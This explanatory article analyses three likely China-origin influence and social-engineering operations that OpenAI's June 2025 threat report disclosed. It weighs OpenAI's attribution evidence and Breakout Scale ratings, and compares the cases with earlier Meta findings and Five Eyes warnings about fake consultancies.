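# Three Chinese Operations in OpenAI's June 2025 Threat Report: Sneer Review, Uncle Spam and VAGue Focus

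## What did OpenAI report in June 2025, and how could it know?

Sneer Review, Uncle Spam and VAGue Focus are OpenAI's names for three groups of ChatGPT users, all of likely Chinese origin, whose accounts the company closed in the first half of 2025. The people behind Sneer Review used ChatGPT to generate social media comments in bulk on subjects of interest to the Chinese government, and to draft a performance review of that work. Uncle Spam's operators wrote posts supporting both sides of American political disputes, some under the names of invented US veterans. The VAGue Focus operators posed as journalists and consultants, apparently to get information from people in the United States and Europe.

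All three cases appear in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a 46-page report on people who abused the company's products. Sneer Review and Uncle Spam are influence operations, meaning coordinated attempts to sway public debate while hiding who is behind them. VAGue Focus combined an influence operation with social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up information or access.

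OpenAI published the report on 5 June 2025. It covers ten cases from the roughly three months since the previous report, in February, and OpenAI judged that four of them probably came from China. Three of the four are the operations discussed here. The fourth involves hackers who asked ChatGPT for help with, among other things, scripts for guessing passwords and scanning servers. Their accounts used infrastructure related to two groups that security researchers call Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda. The remaining cases include a job-application fraud resembling known North Korean schemes, political comments from a marketing firm in the Philippines, and a scam that probably originated in Cambodia. OpenAI did not say how many operations it had shut down in all, so China's share of the misuse can't be calculated from these ten cases.

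The company later reissued cases as separate, shortened web pages whose dates are unreliable. For example, OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) is dated 1 June 2025, but the case first appeared in the report of 5 June.

Five people signed the report: Ben Nimmo, Albert Zhang, Sophia Farquhar, Max Murphy and Kimo Bumanglag. Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, has researched influence operations since 2014. According to his OpenAI (2026) speaker biography, he co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, then became the first head of investigations at the research company Graphika, and later led threat intelligence at Meta. He joined OpenAI in February 2024. By June 2024, according to a Sun Journal profile, he was briefing security officials in Washington on foreign attempts to use ChatGPT to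 sway debate. Zhang came from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and focuses on misuse by actors in China.

Their team looks for abuse of OpenAI's products, investigates it and stops it. OpenAI's job advertisement *Technical Abuse Investigator* suggests that much of the daily work is searching large, complicated datasets for signs of abuse, and that investigators write their own software to do this at scale.

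Every case study has the same four parts. "Actor" covers the accounts that OpenAI banned and what it believes about the people using them. "Behavior" covers how those people worked, including where their material ended up. "Completions" covers the content, meaning the text or images that the model returned in response to prompts. "Impact" gives OpenAI's estimate of what the operation achieved, and for influence operations it normally ends with a numerical rating.

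### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI can see operators' requests for drafts, translations and code, while social media companies see only the later posts and the accounts that publish them. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), argued that this gives AI companies a unique view, because operators bring many different tasks to the same chatbot. One user that winter had generated both comments attacking a Chinese dissident and anti-American articles for Latin American newspapers, which would have looked unrelated from the outside.

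The February report also contains the closest precedent for the June cases. OpenAI had banned a cluster of accounts it called Peer Review, whose users wrote in Chinese and worked mainland Chinese business hours. They drafted sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool and had ChatGPT proofread claims that the tool's findings about protests in the West had gone to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. One account generated what looked like an end-of-year performance review. The investigators could read all this but could confirm very little of it. The tool appeared to run on other companies' models, and OpenAI did not know whether anyone had ever used it.

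In the June report too, prompts are good evidence of what somebody asked for but much weaker evidence of who was asking. One Sneer Review user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, and OpenAI reported the claim but warned that it had no independent evidence for it. The VAGue Focus accounts translated offers to pay for classified documents, but a translation doesn't prove that an offer was sent, and the investigators could not tell whether any had been.

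Public posts close part of this gap. If text that ChatGPT gave a user later appears on X or TikTok, the match is hard to explain unless the user and the account that posted it are connected. OpenAI found such matches in all three operations, and they are probably its strongest evidence. But investigators can't search for matches in private messages. Operators can also reword ChatGPT's output. In February, OpenAI described an Iran-linked user who had apparently done this, so investigators had to compare the meaning of two texts. OpenAI also has no record of anything the operators wrote themselves or with another company's model.

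The operators' language and working hours are some evidence of where they are, but neither is conclusive. The VAGue Focus accounts prompted in Chinese and were mostly active during mainland business hours. For Sneer Review, OpenAI mentioned the Chinese prompts but no hours. China shares its clock time with Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, and the Cambodian scam in the same June report was also the work of Chinese speakers. A user's internet address may not settle the matter either. OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) noted that the operators caught in that case used VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from.

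The Uncle Spam case began with a lead from Meta. Meta had described the same actor in 2022, when it typically posted during the Chinese working day, so OpenAI could compare its own findings with that history. OpenAI's judgement of origin may therefore rest partly on Meta's. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) notes that platforms that name a culprit do not release the technical data behind the decision, which makes such judgements hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI referred to "technical and behavioral indicators" in its case on the Philippines without listing them, and presumably had similar data on the Chinese cases.

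### What "likely China-origin" means

It takes much more evidence to say who ordered an operation than to say where it came from. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, explained why in a post Facebook (2018) published when it removed 32 pages and accounts. Investigators first try to link the activity to the group that carried it out, then try to tie that group to a sponsor, such as a state, which is often harder.

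Stamos listed four kinds of evidence: political motive, signs of coordination between actors, characteristic methods, and technical traces. Facebook would not comment publicly on states' motives, since it lacked an intelligence agency's sources, and would not name anyone based on methods alone, since others can copy them. In this case, Facebook declined to blame the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind much of the abuse of Facebook around the 2016 US election, even though a known agency account had been an administrator of one of the group's pages.

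Smith and colleagues distinguish four degrees of accuracy in an attribution:

- The actors are based in a certain country.
- They are associated with a certain organisation, though it may not have been acting on government policy.
- The organisation has ties to a government, which a procurement contract might show.
- Named individuals did the work, for a known organisation, on behalf of the state.

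"Likely China-origin" belongs to the least accurate kind, at the top of this list, and the word "likely" leaves some doubt even about the country. OpenAI's heading for Uncle Spam omits "likely", but its executive summary counts the case among the four that "likely had a Chinese origin". The phrase could describe a government office, a contractor with government clients, a firm hoping to win such clients, or a group of private enthusiasts.

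The posts' topics do little to narrow this down. OpenAI found that Sneer Review's topics all matched China's geostrategic interests. Smith and colleagues assess such matches using a ten-step spectrum of state responsibility that Jason Healey drew up for cyberattacks. Alignment with a government's narratives can help support a finding of "state-encouraged", where outsiders run the operation and the government encourages it as a matter of policy. A finding of "state-ordered" requires proof of direct command, which is usually found in private or classified records.

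OpenAI named no organisation behind Sneer Review, Uncle Spam or VAGue Focus, but it made more specific attributions where it had more evidence. In the June report it connected the Philippine comments to a named company, Comm&Sense Inc, and said that others had already publicly attributed the hackers to the People's Republic of China. A year later OpenAI judged that one set of accounts probably belonged to a team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. In a second case that year, the prompts repeatedly used terms associated with China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

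### The Breakout Scale

To rate the impact of influence operations, OpenAI uses a scale that Nimmo devised himself, before he worked there. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, sorted operations by how many platforms they reach and how many communities. He spelled out the terms in a later essay, part of a Carnegie Endowment collection that Jackson and Smith (2022) introduced. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. "Platform" covers newspapers and the pronouncements of celebrities as well as social media. The categories, with Nimmo's examples, are these:

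- Category One: one platform, one community. A network of bots that only retweet each other would count.
- Category Two: either several platforms with no escape from the original community, or several communities on a single platform. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without any reaction from real users.
- Category Three: several platforms, and several communities on each. The pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage got this far in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela began to pick up its material.
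- Category Four: mainstream media report the material uncritically. In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts in an article about Starbucks.
- Category Five: celebrities or politicians amplify it. Jeremy Corbyn, as leader of the British opposition, unveiled documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online.
- Category Six: the operation sets off a policy response or some other concrete action, or includes a call for violence. Pakistan's government once summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event that an operation called Indian Chronicles had run.

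A rating applies to one moment in a campaign more than to the whole campaign. Spamouflage mostly stayed in Category Two, but one of its videos reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers.

OpenAI placed two of the three June operations in Category Two and was unsure about the other.

| Operation | Platforms | Languages | Main uses of ChatGPT | Breakout rating |
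|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review | Mainly TikTok and X; some Reddit, Facebook and web forums | Prompts mostly in Chinese; posts in English, Chinese and some Urdu | Short comments and replies in bulk; a few longer posts; internal documents | Low end of Three if the engagement on X and TikTok was real, otherwise lower |
| Uncle Spam | X and Bluesky | Posts in English; prompt language not given | Posts for and against US tariffs; logos for personas (invented identities); code for collecting profile data | Two |
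| VAGue Focus | X and one website | Prompts in Chinese; posts and messages in English | Posts and biographies for personas; translation of messages to targets; basic questions about hacking tools | Low end of Two, public activity only |

For comparison, the February report put another likely China-origin operation, Sponsored Discontent, in Category Four because Latin American news sites had run its articles. At least one article was labeled "sponsored", which suggests the operation paid for the space rather than fooling an editor into running it.

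Sneer Review's rating is in doubt because of inauthentic engagement, meaning comments, likes, views or followers that an operation produces itself or buys. The definition of Category Three is also loose. OpenAI described it as engagement on multiple platforms, but Nimmo's paper requires multiple communities, and a count of likes does not show which communities they came from. Outsiders would struggle to check the rating because OpenAI published screenshots of selected posts but no full list of accounts.

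Even an accurate rating measures how far an operation spread, not whether it persuaded anyone. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presented it as an advantage that analysts don't have to measure changes in the targeted people's behaviour. Nimmo calls what the scale measures "potential impact". In his Carnegie essay, he wrote that "being seen by an audience is not enough for success", though not being seen is a sign of failure.

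That last point holds for operations that need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, argues that the scale works for operations seeking virality but falls short where wide exposure is unnecessary. It quotes Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, which in April 2025 called for additional ways to evaluate operations that rely on building relationships. VAGue Focus is an obvious candidate for such methods, because an offer of paid consulting work can succeed by getting one well-placed person to talk, even if no post receives any likes. OpenAI wrote that it had too little evidence to assess that side of the operation.

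## What did Sneer Review do, and what did its performance review show?

Most of Sneer Review's work consisted of staged conversations. One account, often apparently created for a single post, published a video or comment on TikTok or X, and other accounts run by the same group replied. ChatGPT wrote both the post and the replies. OpenAI judged that the operators wanted to make it look as if real users were reacting.

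One TikTok video was titled "Shutting down #USAID is just the #BEGINNING!", referring to the US government's foreign aid agency. The operators used ChatGPT for the channel's name, the subtitles and every comment visible in the screenshot OpenAI published.

The operators took less care with the accounts. On TikTok, an account with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and accounts with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English. The commenting accounts on X typically had cartoon profile pictures, and some had names associated with cryptocurrency. These names are consistent with accounts bought in bulk or previously used for something else, but OpenAI did not say how the operators got them.

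The operation used other platforms less. On Facebook, the operators used ChatGPT mainly to create names and profile pictures for two Pages that posed as news outlets, each with only a handful of posts. They also generated a few longer texts in Chinese or English. OpenAI found one on Reddit and two on web forums.

### Reversed Front

OpenAI named the operation after its attacks on Reversed Front, a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. The game began as a board game, for which its makers raised about 19 million Taiwan dollars (US$640,000) online, according to Chan and Leung (2025), in *Hong Kong police inadvertently promote a Taiwanese online game with a warning*. A mobile version, Reversed Front: Bonfire, followed in April 2025. Players can pick a side such as Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet or the Uyghurs and try to overthrow the communist regime, or lead the Communists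 against everybody else.

The maker, ESC Taiwan, is more a political group than a games studio. A representative told Aftermath (*Hong Kong's Removal Of Taiwan-Made Video Game Actually Spread The Game Further*, 2025) that it has around 50 members, most of them unpaid volunteers, and fewer than ten game developers. The members come from Taiwan, Hong Kong and China. They originally wanted to connect opponents of the Chinese government, including supporters of independence for Tibet and Xinjiang, and began making games to fund this.

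Sneer Review's operators generated dozens of critical comments about the game in Chinese. They then generated a long article, which appeared on an online forum, claiming that the game had received widespread backlash. Real backlash on that scale would have been surprising for such an obscure game. On 11 June 2025 the mobile version had fewer than 360 ratings on the Apple and Google app stores combined, according to Michigan Public's *Hong Kong police accuse mobile game of promoting 'armed revolution'* (2025).

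The text of OpenAI's web version of the case, *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025), correctly describes the target as a game, but the subtitle wrongly describes it as a "Taiwanese social media influencer".

On 10 June 2025, five days after OpenAI published its findings, Hong Kong's national security police told the public not to download the game. Hong Kong Police Force's *Police remind public not to download or provide funding to mobile application* accused the game of promoting independence for Taiwan and Hong Kong and advocating armed revolution. It warned that recommending the game to others could amount to incitement to secession or subversion, and that having it on a phone could amount to possessing a seditious publication. In-app purchases could also be a crime if the buyer meant to fund secession or subversion. According to Lingua Sinica's *Game Gags*, this was the first time the city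 had publicly condemned a game under its national security laws.

The warning gave the game a lot of publicity. Chan and Leung found it still available in Apple's Hong Kong store at about 8 pm that day, and gone by about 10 the next morning. In between, according to its developers, it became the most downloaded app in that store. Google recorded more than 20,000 searches for its Chinese name in 21 hours, an increase of 1,000%. The download numbers are not public, so it's unclear how many people downloaded it. Google's store had already removed the game in May because it let players choose hateful names.

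No source links the police warning to Sneer Review. An AFP story, Digital Journal's *Hong Kong warns downloading game could be national security crime*, mentions both without connecting them. The comments OpenAI found could not have been a response to the warning, because OpenAI had already banned the accounts and published the case before the police issued it. The comments could have influenced the warning, but there is no evidence that they did. The Chinese authorities had obvious reasons to dislike the game, and these are enough to explain two separate attacks on it.

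### Mahrang Baloch

Sneer Review targeted Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has publicly criticised Chinese investment in the province of Balochistan. According to OpenAI, the network used a TikTok account and a Facebook Page to spread a video with the false claim that she had acted in pornography. The operators then generated hundreds of short comments in English and Urdu, many of which expressed feigned shock.

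OpenAI saw the operators generate 220 comments for a TikTok video that displayed 199. This is the only case where it published both the number generated and the number displayed. OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT had probably written most of the visible comments. That inference is reasonable, because the operators had generated enough comments to fill the thread and had little reason to leave them unused.

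The two totals don't prove that the operation wrote most of the comments under the video, however, because OpenAI did not publish how many comments appeared in both sets. Generated comments were a majority if at least 100 of the 220, or about 45%, were among the 199 displayed. If the operators discarded most of the batch, or TikTok deleted most of it, real users could have written most of the displayed comments. The 220 could also undercount the fake comments, because it excludes any that the operators wrote by hand or with another company's model.

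OpenAI's wording becomes firmer during the case study. The passage about the video says the numbers suggest that most of the comments were generated. The later passage on impact calls "the majority of comments" inauthentic without that qualification. The web version keeps the firmer statement but omits both numbers, so its readers cannot judge it.

Baloch was already the target of a much larger smear campaign at home. The Diplomat's *The Great Balochistan Propaganda War* (2025), published that March, described thousands of accounts that supported the Pakistani state and spread doctored images, fake audio clips and lies about her movement. With so much false material circulating, any damage from Sneer Review's video would be very hard to isolate. In June 2026 a Pakistani anti-terrorism court sentenced Baloch to life in prison over the killing of a paramilitary soldier during a 2024 protest,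 according to Reuters' *Pakistani rights activist Mahrang Baloch sentenced to life in prison* (2026). The Express Tribune's *SC to hear Mahrang's bail plea on Oct 21* (2026) reported that Pakistan's Supreme Court had scheduled a bail hearing for 21 October. There is no evidence that the video played any part in the prosecution.

### USAID

The operators consistently opposed the game and the activist, but their position on the closure of USAID was mixed. They generated short comments, some praising the decision and others criticising it, and posted them on TikTok and X.

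Some of the approving comments argued that US tariffs had caused economic hardship, which made shutting down the aid agency necessary. These comments agreed with the Trump administration about foreign aid while treating the harm from its tariffs as an established fact. That may have been their purpose, since China was a main target of the tariffs. OpenAI did not offer an explanation, and the operation may simply have posted comments on both sides to make the threads look more like a real argument between Americans.

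### How many people did it reach?

OpenAI's figures for Sneer Review's audience range from nothing at all to tens of thousands:

| Platform | Engagement |
|---|---|
| TikTok | About 25,000 likes on two videos combined |
| X | Around 10,000 views for a typical tweet by the main account |
| Reddit | 44 upvotes for one post; two others blocked or removed |
| Facebook | No followers for either Page; one video with over 1,000 likes, 21 shares and no comments |

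The Facebook video is the clearest sign that something was wrong. It had more than 1,000 likes but no comments, which is hard to explain if the likes were real, particularly since the network's Pages had no followers. OpenAI took these numbers as a sign of inauthentic engagement. The network had posted the same video on TikTok, and if the operators bought likes for it on Facebook, they could easily have bought them on TikTok too.

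The views on X are harder to judge because OpenAI did not say how many followers the main account had. In a later case, described in February 2026, OpenAI concluded that an account's follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. The most successful got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 from an account with 827. If Sneer Review's main account was new and had few followers, something else would have to explain its 10,000 views per tweet, such as promotion by X's recommendation system or paid views.

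The 44 upvotes on Reddit are more believable, if only because so few would hardly be worth buying. But the operators could have cast some of them from their own accounts.

Because of these doubts, OpenAI gave Sneer Review a conditional rating. It would place the operation at the low end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale if the engagement on X and TikTok was real, but would lower the rating if more evidence emerged that most of the likes and views were fake. Without that engagement, the operation would be little more than posts on several platforms with few signs of a real audience, which would put it in Category Two.

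Category Two looks like the better choice for Sneer Review, given how OpenAI classified the Philippine marketing firm in the same report. The firm ran five TikTok channels with 6,000 to 12,000 followers each, and at least one of its videos got over a million views. It also flooded its own videos with generated comments. OpenAI warned against trusting the viewing figures and unconditionally put the operation in Category Two. Sneer Review's numbers were smaller, and OpenAI had the same reason to doubt them.

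A low rating may partly reflect how early OpenAI found the operation, which it described as apparently "in its infancy". Banning the ChatGPT accounts did not by itself remove anything from TikTok or X, or stop the operators from switching to another model.

### The internal documents

The operators also used ChatGPT for two documents that look like office paperwork. One was a detailed essay on how members of China's public security organisations, which include the police, should cultivate self-discipline and embody Xi Jinping's teachings on the rule of law. It followed the style of an official public security document. The other was a performance review of the operation.

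According to OpenAI, the performance review described in detail how the operators had set up and run the operation. It included timelines, the platforms they targeted and the routine work of maintaining accounts, starting with basic instructions to log into each one and check its activity. OpenAI compared this description with the network's public activity and found that they matched closely.

This match is strong evidence of organised work. Investigators could check the performance review against posts on TikTok and X, whereas in the Peer Review case OpenAI could not establish that anyone had used the tool it read about. Whoever supplied the details for the review evidently knew how the network operated. The document also implies a boss or client who expected an account of the work, and the maintenance instructions suggest a routine that several people could follow.

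The performance review would be even stronger evidence if outsiders could read it. OpenAI published no excerpts, so readers have to rely on its judgment of how closely the review matched the operation's activity. Some of the procedures, such as logging into accounts, are so basic that almost any network of fake accounts would follow them. A match on dates or choice of platforms would be much stronger evidence, but OpenAI did not specify which details matched.

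The review also doesn't identify the employer. Either a government office or a private contractor might ask for one. The only direct statement about the employer is one user's claim to work for the Propaganda Department, which OpenAI could not verify. Users sometimes invent a job to get a more suitable answer from a chatbot. The match between the review and the posts confirms what the operators did, but it doesn't show who paid them. The essay doesn't clearly support the user's claim either, because it was about the public security system, which is a separate bureaucracy from the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. A contractor could have worked for both, or different users could have had different employers.

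### The "cyber special operations" reports

In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case with much more revealing paperwork. It had banned a ChatGPT account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mainly asked the model to edit periodic status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. OpenAI did not connect these operations to Sneer Review.

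The scale was far larger than anything visible in Sneer Review. One report claimed that 300 operators worked in the user's province alone, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The user described thousands of accounts and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. Some methods, such as mass posting and sexual smears, resembled Sneer Review's, but others were much more threatening. According to the user, operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and had forged documents from a US county court to try to get a social media account taken down. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that Nimmo told reporters "it's industrialized".

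In mid-October 2025 the same user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan had six parts:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about Takaichi
- sending complaints about Takaichi's stance on immigration to Japanese politicians, from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents
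- using fake accounts and local internet users to stir up pressure over the cost of living
- accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings
- directing public anger at US tariffs, to distract from relations with China
- spreading positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to advise on the campaign. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on it, so it had apparently gone ahead anyway. The refusal did little more than deny the operators OpenAI's help. The user's reports mentioned Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which teams could run on their own computers, where no outside company could refuse a request or close an account.

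OpenAI mentioned no refusals in the Sneer Review case. One likely reason is that a request for a short comment about foreign aid looks harmless by itself, whereas the Takaichi plan named its victim and explicitly described the deception.

As with Sneer Review, investigators checked the documents against public posts. The Takaichi report listed hashtags, including an unusual Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", and OpenAI found the phrase on X, the art site Pixiv and Blogspot from late October. The user also claimed that operators in an earlier operation had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported on such a rumour in 2023. *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence* described the findings as confirming what overseas dissidents had experienced for years.

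OpenAI had the comments generated for Sneer Review and could match them to posts, but it knew little about the organisation behind them. In the later case, it found a link to law enforcement and many details about staffing, but the posts it identified did not appear to come from its models. It also could not confirm everything the user claimed, particularly about offline harassment.

Posting at scale did not guarantee an audience either. The YouTube videos attacking Takaichi had single-digit view counts, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The user reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Another update recorded more than 50,000 posts by the user's unit on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not check that count, but people reporting on their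 own work rarely have a reason to understate its success.

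## What did Uncle Spam and VAGue Focus do?

The people behind Uncle Spam had posed as Americans before, with very little success. OpenAI's investigation started with a lead from Meta, which in September 2022 had removed an earlier network run by the same actor. Nimmo and Agranovich, both then at Meta, announced the removal in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia* (2022), which describes four small and largely separate campaigns between autumn 2021 and September 2022. In the United States, the operators targeted people on both sides of politics. In the Czech Republic, they mainly criticised the government for supporting Ukraine. This was the first Chinese network removed by Meta that focused on American domestic politics ahead of the midterm elections, as earlier ones had mostly criticised the United States to audiences in other countries.

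Hardly anyone noticed the four campaigns. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) counted 81 Facebook accounts, eight Pages, one Group and two Instagram accounts across them. About 20 accounts followed one or more of the Pages, around 250 had joined the Group, and fewer than 100 followed one or more of the Instagram accounts. Some of the few people who responded called the posts fake.

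The accounts' posting hours didn't help them reach Americans. KVIA, a Texas television station, quoted Meta's finding that the accounts mostly kept to a nine-to-five, Monday-to-Friday schedule in China, 12 hours ahead of Florida. According to Business Insider, Meta also noticed a long lunch break and concluded that the operators were mostly posting while Americans slept.

### Tariffs and veterans

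By 2025 the operators were using ChatGPT to generate posts for and against tariffs, and OpenAI found examples of both on X. The accounts often produced opposing political content in the same session, so the two sides are unlikely to have come from different people with different opinions. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably wanted to exploit existing divisions rather than promote an ideology.

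That explanation fits the tariff posts better than the personas. The operators generated logos for profile pictures, focusing on invented US veterans who criticised the Trump administration. One Bluesky account had a generated logo reading "Veterans for Justice". OpenAI described no matching group of veterans who supported the administration. It also didn't publish how many posts took each side, so the operation may have been less balanced than the tariff examples suggest.

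Chinese operators had tried a similar disguise before. Engadget's *Meta takes down Chinese Facebook accounts posing as US military families* described a network of 33 Facebook accounts, with about 3,000 followers, that Meta reported in February 2024. In May 2025, Meta's *First Quarter Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) described a newer Chinese network aimed at Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan, and linked it to both the 2022 network and the one that posed as military families. This indirectly connects Uncle Spam's predecessor to the military-family accounts. Meta did not explain what the links were, and OpenAI did not mention the 2024 network in its case study.

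### Posting times and profile data

Uncle Spam's operators asked ChatGPT when they should post to get the most engagement. OpenAI thought this might be a sign that they had learned from 2022, when they posted during Chinese office hours. They could easily have known about that mistake, since Meta had published it. But anyone promoting something on social media might ask the same question, and OpenAI did not say what time the 2025 posts went out. OpenAI's explanation would be much more convincing if those posts appeared during the American day. The shorter web version of the case, OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025), omits the comparison with 2022.

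The operators also repeatedly asked for code and methods to collect data from X and Bluesky, including user profiles and lists of followers. They wanted help analysing the profiles for people's personal characteristics and the organisations they belonged to. OpenAI inferred from these requests that the operators might have been sorting people into categories or working out associations between them.

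The operators could have wanted to find receptive audiences for their posts, make their personas more realistic, or identify individuals for someone else to watch or approach. The last purpose would be the most worrying for the people concerned, but nothing OpenAI published makes it more likely than the other two. OpenAI did not report whose profiles the operators were interested in, whether they ran the code, or what they collected. In the subtitle of the web version, OpenAI says the accounts researched "people, movements, and online communities", but the case itself contains nothing about movements.

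As in 2022, the operation found almost no audience. Most of its posts on X received few or no likes or reposts, and only a handful did better. Some accounts had thousands of followers, but these followers rarely reacted to posts, and OpenAI could not tell whether they were real. OpenAI put Uncle Spam in Category Two of the Breakout Scale. It named the operation partly for its volume of content, but did not say how many posts or accounts it had.

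### VAGue Focus and its three fronts

The VAGue Focus operators were more interested in getting information from particular people than in reaching a large audience. They pretended to work for three organisations: Focus Lens News, BrightWave Media Europe and Visionary Advisory Group, or VAG. They presented Focus Lens News as an independent European outlet for news and analysis, while VAG's website described it as a geopolitical consultancy in Turkey. Several supposed Focus Lens journalists also listed VAG as an employer in their X biographies, which was odd for reporters at an independent outlet. OpenAI published almost nothing about BrightWave beyond its name.

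The operators themselves told ChatGPT that the three organisations were fronts for collecting and analysing intelligence. They used the model in four ways:

- They generated posts and biographies for X accounts that posed as journalists and geopolitical analysts. This was the most common use.
- They polished and translated correspondence to a US senator about the nomination of an administration official.
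- They asked basic questions about tools for attacking computer networks. ChatGPT explained in general terms what the tools do, and OpenAI judged that the users had little expertise.
- They translated messages from Chinese into English that seemed designed to start a conversation and then extract information.

In one set of instructions, the operators claimed that VAG was looking for information about US economic and financial policy and would pay $2,000 an hour for an interview. Consultancies do pay experts for interviews, so a recipient might not have found this offer suspicious. The operators also translated offers to pay for classified documents, which no legitimate consultancy would make. Other translated messages asked how to send messages in bulk and get past the checks that encrypted messaging apps use to block automated accounts. This suggests that the operators planned to contact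 many people, although OpenAI did not say whether they did.

OpenAI could confirm only some of this activity outside ChatGPT:

| Material | Sent or posted? | Any response? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and biographies for personas | Yes, on X | Little engagement from real users |
| Replies to journalists and researchers | Yes, publicly on X | None reported |
| Apparent private messages | Unknown | Probably few replies |
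| Offer of $2,000 an hour | Unknown | Unknown |
| Offers to buy classified documents | Unknown | Unknown |
| Correspondence to a US senator | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI inferred from the operators' use of ChatGPT that few targets replied. It didn't explain why, but operators who needed ChatGPT to write to their targets in English would probably have needed help with the replies too. They could have used another translation tool for those, so the lack of visible replies is only moderate evidence that the approaches failed. OpenAI could not determine whether any targets shared information.

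The web version, OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025), could easily give readers a more alarming impression. It mentions the $2,000 offer and the classified documents but omits OpenAI's statement that it had no evidence of anyone sending these offers. Its subtitle also refers to "influence activity targeting critics", though the case study describes no campaign against critics.

### The Chinese text on the Turkish website

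VAG's website had Turkish and English versions. The menu on the English contact page included the Chinese characters 聯絡, meaning "contact us". OpenAI found no other Chinese text on the site. A Turkish consultancy would have little reason to include Chinese text, so the characters support OpenAI's view that the company was not what it claimed to be.

The menu is weaker evidence of where the operators were. Its two characters are in the traditional script, which is standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, while mainland China uses simplified characters. OpenAI did not comment on this. In a later case, from February 2026, it reasoned that people who claimed to be in Hong Kong but typed in simplified characters were probably on the mainland. The same reasoning would suggest that whoever made VAG's menu was not from the mainland. The simplest explanation may be that the operators used a website template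 or hired a developer from Taiwan or Hong Kong. OpenAI's attribution did not depend on the menu alone, but the operators' language and working hours would also fit Taiwan or Hong Kong.

### Nine accounts and a sales pitch

Some of the operators' text resembled marketing material for a much larger business. They claimed to use machine learning and automated data collection to find influential people and topics on social media. They also claimed to run fake social media campaigns and recruit intelligence sources through social engineering. OpenAI could not verify these claims. It found similar activity, such as an X account sending a researcher an unsolicited message, but on what it called "a strikingly small scale". It identified nine X accounts and one website.

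Only the Focus Lens News account had a large following, with 17,000 followers. It was created in November 2014 under another name, posted for three days, and then stayed inactive until mid-2024. OpenAI considered this typical of accounts that have been hacked and put to a new use, and warned against trusting the follower count. Three days of posts would rarely attract 17,000 followers, so the operators may have bought them after taking over the account, or bought the account with the followers included.

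OpenAI rated the public part of VAGue Focus at the low end of Category Two but did not rate the private approaches because it lacked evidence. The rating therefore covers only the part that probably mattered least to the operators, since the X accounts may have existed mainly to make the fronts look real to anyone who checked.

### Other fake consultancies

Chinese intelligence was recruiting people through fake consultancies long before ChatGPT existed. In a May 2025 memo, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security research institute in Washington, described a well-documented example (FDD, 2025). Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, set up a fake consultancy in 2018 and advertised jobs on LinkedIn. He collected more than 400 résumés, over 90% of them from US military and government personnel with security clearances, and passed them to Chinese intelligence. A US court sent him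 to prison in 2020.

Security services now describe the method as routine. On 3 June 2026, according to MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026), agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned about it. The text, published as the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, blames China's military intelligence services and describes a gradual process:

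1. Recruiters pose as a consultancy or think tank outside China and advertise for analysts on sites such as LinkedIn and Upwork. They rank applicants by their likely access to sensitive information.
2. They hold any interviews online and may begin asking about government contacts.
3. They commission a trial report on a subject such as trade or defence in the Indo-Pacific.
4. They explain that the client needs more privileged information, and usually move the conversation to an encrypted app at some point.
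5. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, and may offer more for sensitive material.

Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026) noted that Beijing has repeatedly called such accusations "pure fabrication and malicious slander".

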